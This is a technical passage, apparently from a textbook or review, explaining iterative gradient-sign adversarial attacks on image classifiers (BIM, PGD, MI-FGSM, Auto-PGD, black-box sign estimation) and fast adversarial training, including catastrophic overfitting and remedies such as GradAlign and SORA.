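FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget in one step, based on a single gradient. An iterated attack takes a short sign step, recomputes the gradient at the perturbed image and repeats, often for 7 to 100 steps. This lets it change direction where the loss function is curved, but a 40-step attack takes about 40 times as much computation as FGSM.

### The basic iterative method

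Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest version, which they called the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean picture and repeats one update:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big( x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_t, y)) \big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attack's step size. The clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range of brightness. For pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the formula for pixel $i$ is

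$$\mathrm{Clip}(z)_i = \min\{255, \; x_i + \epsilon, \; \max\{0, \; x_i - \epsilon, \; z_i\}\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel that starts at 100 can move between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 can move between 242 and 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. They took $\min(\epsilon + 4, \, 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, which is 10 for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$. This gives a pixel enough steps to reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too slow. Other papers call the method I-FGSM and often set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for an attack of $T$ steps. No pixel can then exceed the budget, but a pixel uses all of it only if its derivative has the same sign at every step.

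They compared the method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at $\epsilon = 2$, but increasing $\epsilon$ hardly strengthened the attack until $\epsilon$ passed 32, when the perturbation had also begun to make the images unrecognizable to people. The iterative method did better than FGSM for $\epsilon$ below 48 and stopped improving after that. A targeted version, which aimed for the label the network considered least likely, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small $\epsilon$.

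### Clipping as a projection

Without the clipping, the update is sign descent applied to the input, with the direction reversed. The clipping makes it a projected method, which takes a step and then returns to the nearest permitted point. If $B$ is the set of permitted pictures, the Euclidean projection of a point $z$ is

$$P(z) = \arg\min_{u \in B} \; \sum_i (u_i - z_i)^2.$$

The limits in $B$ apply to each pixel separately, and the sum has one term per pixel, so we can solve the problem one pixel at a time, as in the proof for the sign step. Pixel $i$ may take any value from $l_i = \max(0, x_i - \epsilon)$ to $h_i = \min(255, x_i + \epsilon)$. If $z_i$ lies in this interval, the best choice is $u_i = z_i$. If $z_i$ is above $h_i$, the nearest permitted value is $h_i$, and if it is below $l_i$, the nearest is $l_i$. Clipping produces these same values, so it is the exact projection. *Optimizing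 the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) also equates clipping with projection.

Clipping minimizes every $|u_i - z_i|$ at once, so the clipped picture is also a nearest permitted point under the $\ell_1$ norm and the max norm. With a Euclidean budget, an attacker can shrink the perturbation to the permitted length and then clip the brightness, but the resulting picture, though permitted, is usually not the nearest one.

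### What recomputing the gradient gains

A loss with two inputs shows how FGSM can fail where short steps succeed. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes to two pixels, each at most 0.5 in size, and let

$$L = \delta_1 + 0.5\,\delta_2 - 4\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

The gradient is $(1 - 4\delta_2, \; 0.5 - 4\delta_1)$, which equals $(1, 0.5)$ at the start. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.75 there, but the true loss is $-0.25$, below its starting value of 0, so the attack has improved the model's answer.

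Sign steps of 0.1 take a different route:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.14 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.23 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.4, 0.0) | 0.40 |
| 5 | (1.0, −1.1) | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.65 |
| 6 | (1.4, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.80 |
| 7 | (1.8, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.95 |
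| 8 | (2.2, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.4) | 1.10 |
| 9 | (2.6, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.25 |

Raising either pixel alone increases the loss, but raising both brings in the product term, which lowers it. The derivative for the second pixel is positive only while $\delta_1$ is below 0.125. After two steps $\delta_1$ is above that value, so the derivative is negative and the attack begins lowering the second pixel. FGSM raises both pixels because it computes the gradient only at the start. From the sixth step on, clipping holds the first pixel at 0.5 while the second continues to fall.

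No permitted perturbation gives a loss above 1.25. The loss is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed, so its maximum is at a corner of the permitted square, and the other three corners give 0.75, $-0.25$ and $-1.75$.

The common setting $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ would have done worse with the same step length. It allows only five steps of 0.1, so the attack would end at $(0.5, -0.1)$ with a loss of 0.65. The second pixel increases for two steps and then takes two more to return to its starting value. An attack therefore needs more than $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps if signs change.

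### Random starts and restarts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds random starting points to the basic iterative method. The name is standard even though the attack raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. Under the max norm, the procedure is:

1. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each pixel, and clip the result to the valid range.
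2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken $T$ sign steps.
6. Start again from a new random point if time allows, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

The two-pixel loss shows why an attacker might want several starts. It has a second local maximum over the permitted square at $(-0.5, 0.5)$, where the loss is 0.75. With very short sign steps, every start with $\delta_2 > \delta_1 + 0.125$ ends there instead of at the best corner. These starts make up 38% of the square, so one random start misses the best corner 38% of the time, while five independent starts all miss it less than 1% of the time. In this example, a start at the clean picture reaches the best corner.

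The starting point mattered less in the networks that Mądry and colleagues studied. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the final losses were close together. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original picture, so the linear approximation there predicts a fall in the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. They acknowledge that their runs can't rule out a few isolated, higher maxima that gradient steps rarely reach.

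More steps and more restarts still found some extra errors. The table gives the accuracy of two networks that had been through adversarial training with PGD. (An ordinary network would make a poor test, because FGSM alone cut the accuracy of one on MNIST from 99.2% to 6.4%.)

| Attack | MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
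| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Longer runs may do better partly because a short run can't move a pixel across its whole allowed range. The MNIST attack used steps of 0.01, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the range needs 60 steps to reach the other. On CIFAR-10 the steps were 2/255, so seven steps move a pixel by at most 14/255, while the range is 16/255 wide.

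### Attack versions of other optimisers

Several refinements of sign descent have counterparts among the attacks. The counterpart of signSGD with momentum is the momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum $m$ of the input gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}\big(x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(m)\big).$$

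$\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade, and with $\mu = 0$ the method is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm because gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, and a few large ones would otherwise dominate the sum.

In signSGD, momentum averages out the noise from small batches. An attacker with access to the weights computes an exact gradient for a single picture, so momentum in MI-FGSM instead averages gradients from different points along the path. Dong and colleagues argue that plain iteration fits the perturbation too closely to one network, so that it fails on others. Their results support this. On Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of pictures, and both iterative methods succeeded on all of them. When they showed the same perturbed pictures to a different network, Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for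 I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step-size schedule, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It starts with long steps. If the loss is no longer rising reliably at set points in the run, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The attacker chooses only the number of steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with a fixed step levelled off early, with or without momentum, while Auto-PGD continued to improve and ended with a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy.

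In a black-box attack, the attacker has to estimate the gradient. If the model returns its probabilities, differences in loss between nearby pictures are enough. For a picture with $n$ pixels, random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ of length 1 and a small distance $h$, one estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{n}{qh} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \big[ L(x + h u_j) - L(x) \big] \, u_j.$$

Each term measures the slope along one direction. The factor $n$ compensates for the small part of the gradient that a random direction captures on average, but it does not change the estimate's sign. One estimate needs $q + 1$ queries. Liu and colleagues prove a convergence bound proportional to $\sqrt{n}/\sqrt{T}$ for zeroth-order signSGD, which takes the sign of such estimates. After the same number of steps, this bound is weaker than signSGD's by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a 224 by 224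 pixel colour picture.

The attacker can also search for the gradient's signs directly, without estimating the sizes of its entries, as in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019). For a guessed pattern of signs $s$, the measured slope $[L(x + hs) - L(x)]/h$ is about $\langle \nabla_x L, s \rangle$. This inner product is largest when every sign is right, so the attacker can flip part of the pattern and keep the change if the slope increases.

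Signs are even more natural when the model returns only a label. The attacker then looks for the direction in which the label changes after the shortest distance. A single query is enough to check whether a slight turn shortens that distance. The attacker tries the new direction at the old distance, and if the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer. This test gives the sign of the slope of the distance, but not its size.

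### Why the one-step proof does not settle the many-step case

The proof that the sign step is steepest assumes a limit on how much the step can change each pixel. In FGSM, which takes a single step, that limit is the perturbation budget. In an iterated attack, the budget limits only the total perturbation over all steps, and the attacker chooses $\alpha$. A step that moves one pixel by $3\alpha$ and another by $0.1\alpha$ is also allowed if both pixels stay within the budget.

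If the loss were exactly linear, the form of the step would affect only the speed of the attack. Projected steps along the raw gradient would also push every pixel with a nonzero derivative $g_i$ to the edge of its range, and so reach the FGSM perturbation, which the proof shows is the best one for a linear loss. Each of these pixels would need about $\epsilon/(\alpha |g_i|)$ steps, which could be a very large number if the derivative is small.

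On a curved loss, each step also determines where the attacker computes the next gradient, and the best single step may lead to a worse place. Take the loss

$$L = 2.3\,\delta_1 + 1.3\,\delta_2 - 2\,\delta_1^2 - 4\,\delta_1\delta_2,$$

again with changes of at most 0.5. Its gradient is $(2.3 - 4\delta_1 - 4\delta_2, \; 1.3 - 4\delta_1)$. From the origin, three sign steps of 0.1 lead to $(0.3, 0.3)$, where the gradient is $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The first pixel now turns back while the second continues to rise. After two more steps, the attack alternates forever between $(0.1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, and the loss never exceeds 0.66. Shorter sign steps end up in nearly the same place.

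Raw gradient steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ first move to $(0.23, 0.13)$. The first pixel moves farther than the second, so the second pixel's derivative changes sign first. After 17 steps the attack reaches $(0.5, -0.5)$, where the loss is 1, the highest value in the square. It gets there because raw gradient steps keep the relative sizes of the two derivatives, which the sign discards.

The example shows only that the one-step proof doesn't establish which method is better, not that raw gradients are better in general. If the loss had a tall enough bump around $(0.1, 0.5)$, the sign steps would do better.

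The alternation at the end is the same oscillation that fixed sign steps cause in training. Tao and colleagues consider it a serious flaw and propose replacing the sign with a scaling based on past gradients. The sign divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value. AdaGrad, an older optimiser, instead divides it by the root mean square of all that pixel's gradients so far. Their attack, AdaMI, applies a similar scaling to the momentum and shortens its steps over time. They prove that it converges if the loss is concave in the input, like a single hill.

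That assumption is doubtful, because cross-entropy is convex in the input wherever the scores are close to linear in it. Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss was convex along the line between two maxima. Convergence also matters less in an attack than in ordinary optimisation, because the attacker can keep the best image from the run and needs only one wrong answer from the model.

### Whether the sign helps in practice

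Mądry and colleagues said they used the sign because it made the step size easier to choose. A sign step of 0.01 changes each pixel by 0.01, whatever the model. Raw gradients have no fixed scale. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) reports that most raw gradient entries on MNIST lie between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, while the pixels range from 0 to 1.

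The gradient's scale also changes during an attack. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the score $s$ has size $1/(1 + e^s)$, which is about 0.00005 at $s = 10$, where the model is confidently right, and 0.5 at the decision boundary. A step size that suits the end of the attack would hardly change the picture at the start. Taking the sign solves this, but so would any rescaling of the gradient to a fixed size. The sign is therefore useful beyond convenience only if the relative sizes of the entries don't matter.

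Liu and Tsang tested this by keeping some information about the sizes of the gradient's entries. They divide the gradient by its largest entry, multiply by a whole number $b$ and round so that every nonzero entry becomes a whole number between 1 and $b$ in size. With $b = 1$, the result is the sign of the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, with a budget of 16/255, 10 steps with $b = 1000$ cut accuracy to 24.91%, compared with 28.98% for PGD. After 100 steps, the accuracies were almost equal, at 13.87% and 14.02%. With a budget of 8/255, the new method lowered accuracy more than PGD after 10 steps and slightly less after 100.

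The early lead is hard to interpret because a larger $b$ also makes many steps longer. On MNIST, Liu and Tsang's method reduced accuracy to 88.89% in 20 steps, while PGD reduced it to 94.26%. But with the default step size $\alpha = 0.01$, 20 sign steps can move a pixel by at most 0.2, which is less than the budget of 0.3. A larger $\alpha$ might have closed much of the gap.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, made a fairer comparison by tuning the step size of each method. They also found a problem with the obvious alternative. If an attacker drops the sign and still clips after every step, the clipping discards most of the size information, since many pixels are soon at the edge. Their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation $\delta$ that may leave the budget, and clips it only to compute the gradient and to produce the final picture:

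$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \, \nabla_x L\big(w, \; x + \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon(\delta), \; y\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon$ limits each entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Suppose a pixel's hidden value has reached $5\epsilon$. If a small gradient in the other direction lowers it to $4.8\epsilon$, the visible pixel stays at the edge of its range. In PGD, the same gradient would move the pixel inwards by a full step. The hidden variable stores what clipping removes, much as error feedback stores what the sign removes. Optimisation theorists call this scheme lazy projection, or dual averaging.

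The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the edge after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD without the sign | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

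The first column is consistent with the one-step proof, because PGD's first step started from a random point and moved only 31.7% of the pixels to the edge, so it was not the full FGSM step. By the seventh step, RGD's lead over PGD had fallen from almost 10 points to 0.31.

Yang and colleagues ran 19 such seven-step comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RGD was at least as strong as PGD in all of them, but its lead never exceeded 1.2 points. Dropping the sign without adding the hidden variable made the attack weaker in 15 of the 19. RGD's advantage therefore depends on the hidden variable as well as the raw gradient, and PGD with the same hidden variable would be the natural control.

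They explain the strength of sign steps with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise at each step. This bound grows with the change in the perturbation, which sign steps keep large. The theorem therefore shows that a very small change can't raise the loss much, but it doesn't show that a large change will.

With more steps, PGD did nearly as well as RGD. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD run with RGD. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points across 11 models and left it unchanged on one of them. The choice between sign and raw gradient hardly matters when measuring a model's robustness with a long attack.

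The choice seems to matter more when the perturbed picture has to fool a network other than the one the attacker used. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, argue that the sign step points away from the gradient and is therefore biased. For a gradient $g$ with $n$ nonzero entries, the angle $\theta$ between the two satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n} \, \|g\|_2},$$

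which is the square root of the density $\phi(g)$. It is 1 when all the entries have equal size. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, it is about 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. But this is a bias only under a Euclidean limit, and the limit here is on each pixel.

Cheng and colleagues tried two replacements for the sign. One rescales the gradient to the Euclidean length of the sign step. The other uses a larger or smaller factor, chosen by experiment, so that some pixels move by more than $\alpha$ and others by less. They tested both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with $\epsilon = 16/255$ and 10 steps. All the methods succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the attacked network, so those results don't show which is best. Perturbations built for Inception v3 succeeded against Inception v4 in 29.4% of cases with the sign, 41.9% with the first replacement and 48.7% with the second. With momentum,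 the rates were much closer, at 55.1%, 56.2% and 59.0%.

Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and perturbations built for the network ResNet-34. Again almost every attack succeeded on that network. On Inception v3, the success rate was 20.6% for I-FGSM and 21.4% for their version of AdaGrad. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its rate by 16.2 points to 36.8%, and replacing the sign in the momentum attack, which gives AdaMI, raised it another 1.6 points to 38.4%.

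## Training a model on gradient-sign attacks

A 100-step attack is practical for testing a finished model, but adversarial training runs an attack on every batch, so the compute an attack takes matters much more. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on FGSM examples in the paper that introduced the attack. This training can produce a robust model, but it can also fail suddenly.

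### The nested objective

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is a search for the worst permitted perturbation of each picture, and the outer minimisation is a search for weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. Each picture has its own $\delta_i$, so there is a separate inner problem for every picture. These problems are too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack such as FGSM or PGD to approximate the solutions.

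Each training step attacks the pictures in a batch using the current weights, computes the weight gradient at the perturbed pictures with every $\delta_i$ held fixed, and updates the weights with SGD or another optimiser. If each $\delta_i$ is the unique exact maximiser, this weight gradient equals the gradient of the nested objective, by Danskin's theorem.

An attack of $N$ steps adds $N$ gradient computations to the one that ordinary training needs. Training on ten-step PGD therefore takes about 11 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, and training on FGSM takes about twice as much.

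### The gradient penalty

To first order, FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Putting this into the outer problem shows what one-step training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L(w, x_i, y_i) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(w, x_i, y_i)\|_1 \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises sensitivity to the pixels. Finlay and colleagues prove that the two objectives differ only by terms of order $\epsilon^2$.

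Adversarial training applies this penalty without computing any second derivatives explicitly. Let $s = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. With $s$ held fixed, the weight gradient at the perturbed picture is

$$\nabla_w L(w, x + \epsilon s, y) \approx \nabla_w \Big[ L(w, x, y) + \epsilon \, \langle \nabla_x L(w, x, y), s \rangle \Big].$$

The inner product equals $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. If no entry of $\nabla_x L$ is zero, a small change in the weights leaves the signs unchanged, so the right-hand side is the gradient of the penalised loss.

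The same derivation works for any attack norm, with the predicted rise in the loss, $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_*$, as the penalty. Training on one-step attacks under the Euclidean norm therefore penalises the Euclidean length of the input gradient, and training on $\ell_1$ attacks penalises its largest entry. Lyu and colleagues derived this family of penalties and preferred the Euclidean one. They considered the $\ell_1$ penalty unnatural because it doesn't treat all directions alike, and the max-norm penalty unappealing because it acts on only one entry at a time. Those are reasonable concerns about accuracy on clean pictures, but a defender also has to consider which attacks to expect. When Finlay and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with Euclidean perturbations, the median length that caused an error was 0.09 for an undefended network, 0.18 after FGSM training and 0.30 after training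 on Euclidean steps.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. As in logistic regression, it lowers the score $s = y(w^\top x + b)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the most that any permitted perturbation can. If the loss is a decreasing function $\ell(s)$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(y(w^\top (x + \delta) + b)\big) = \ell\big(s - \epsilon \|w\|_1\big).$$

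Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from every score. If the attack is bounded in another norm, the amount subtracted is $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of that norm. Larger weights alone don't help, because doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both the score and the amount subtracted. Training has to find weights that give high scores relative to their $\ell_1$ norm.

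Subtracting $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from the score differs from the common practice of adding a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. In logistic regression, an example affects the weights in proportion to $1/(1 + e^{s'})$, where $s' = s - \epsilon\|w\|_1$ is the score after the attack. That factor is 0.5 when $s' = 0$ and 0.007 when $s' = 5$, so the subtraction hardly matters for examples whose scores stay high after the attack, whereas an added penalty keeps shrinking the weights however high the scores are.

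With more than two labels, even a linear classifier may have no such simple solution. The attacker can reduce the score of the correct label $y$ relative to another label $j$ by up to $\epsilon\|w_y - w_j\|_1$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the weights for the two labels, but the perturbation that does this generally has different signs for each $j$.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that FGSM training could work far better than most researchers believed. It also named the method's characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which a fairly robust network loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD, often within one pass over the data. The network still resists the FGSM attack used in training, so the training loss does not reveal the failure.

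The networks were ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts. The random-start version trains on examples made by taking one PGD step of size $\alpha$ from a random starting point.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
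| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 min |
| Random start, $\alpha = 8/255$ | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| Random start, $\alpha = 10/255$ | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| Random start, $\alpha = 16/255$ | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

The best one-step version came within 5 points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues also used an exact verification method, which finds the true worst case for small networks. At a budget of 0.1, the verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness didn't depend on a weak test.

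Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass over the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM's single step had been finding nearly the worst perturbation.

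### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ unless its derivative is zero, so the network never trains on anything between the clean picture and the corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was evidently unnecessary when the attack found good corners.

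They argue that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. Averaged over starting points, the root mean square change to a pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 10/255$, this comes to about 7/255. With $\alpha = 16/255$ it is the full 8/255, because such a long step takes every pixel to the edge from any starting point. That version collapsed in the table above. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.35% with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with the full step, while FGSM with random starts reached 45.60%.

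Shortening the perturbation only raises the budget at which training fails. Without early stopping, random-start training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy under attack fell to 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it already failed at 8/255.

### A breakdown of the linear approximation

FGSM finds the worst perturbation when the input gradient is constant within the budget. One-step training doesn't enforce that condition, and it can reward a network for violating it. Suppose that the loss along the line from a clean picture to its FGSM version is

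$$L_0 + 4h\,u(1 - u),$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at the clean picture to 1 at the FGSM version. The slope at the start predicts a rise of $4h$. The true loss rises by $h$ at the midpoint and is back at $L_0$ by the end. FGSM training computes the loss only at $u = 1$, so the height of the hump has no effect on the objective, while PGD with short steps can stop near the top. The second-order term here is $-4h$, as large as the first-order one, so the objective no longer resembles the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty.

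Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this breakdown with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at a picture and at a random point within the budget around it. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the breakdown. It is high in untrained networks (0.85 in theirs), which explains why FGSM training works at first.

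A network with a single convolutional layer of four filters collapsed in the same way, so the collapse doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, so even a small random change to the image switched on many ReLUs and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

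$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_\eta \big[ 1 - \cos\big( \nabla_x L(w, x, y), \, \nabla_x L(w, x + \eta, y) \big) \big].$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise within the budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
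| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every case, which supports the explanation. But differentiating the input gradients made training take three times as long as with plain FGSM. Two-step PGD adds only one gradient computation to FGSM training and did better than GradAlign at 8/255. GradAlign was worth the extra computation at 16/255, where two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs.

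ImageNet only partly fits the pattern. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse there at budgets up to 6/255, while the random-start version fell to 0.1% at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat those runs with different seeds, so the difference may have been due to chance.

### Explanations and remedies since 2025

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the hump in collapsed networks. One network trained at 8/255 resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has learned to resist particular step lengths. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a related effect, in which some one-step perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it. A few of these perturbations appear before the collapse and are an early sign of it.

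SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, chooses the step length from the curvature. Write $g$ for the input gradient, $p$ for its sign and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Then

$$L(x + \alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha \|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \, p^\top H p.$$

If the loss curves downwards along $p$, the peak is at $\alpha^* = \|g\|_1 / |p^\top H p|$. Nobody needs to compute $H$ to find it. If $g'$ is the gradient after a step of length $\alpha$, the ratio of the final slope to the initial one is $v = p^\top g' / \|g\|_1$, and

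$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}.$$

In the example with the hump, the slope is $4h$ at the start and $-4h$ at the end, so $v = -1$ and the formula halves the step, which then ends exactly at the top. The weight update already runs a backward pass at the perturbed picture, so getting $g'$ takes almost no extra computation. SORA replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, averages $v$ over earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$.

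The cosine between $g$ and $g'$ also gives an early warning and takes little compute. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before a gap was visible between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD.

On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always chose the longest step allowed, so CIFAR-10 hardly tests the method. PathMNIST, a set of medical images, was harder. Two earlier remedies that use one-step attacks, N-FGSM and AAER, kept only 1.9% accuracy there, while SORA kept 35.5%. Both figures are under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD. The earlier methods were run with their published settings, but a further search found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and the usual data sets.

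*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) looks for the failure in the weights. In the 100 batches around one collapse, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. A training objective that ignores the hump would produce this result, because it would not push the weights back toward the robust ones.

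The collapse may sometimes even lower the training objective. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the loss under FGSM fell while the loss under PGD grew about tenfold. Pan accepts that under plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and moves the average the same way.

The remedy resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. This requires a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust, so Pan also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but three of the latter never triggered a reset, so part of the improvement may be luck. A comparison of two thresholds on the same seed is stronger evidence. The run with the 8-point threshold recovered and finished at 50.61%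 accuracy under AutoAttack, while a 10-point threshold delayed the reset by one epoch and the run finished at 7.94%.

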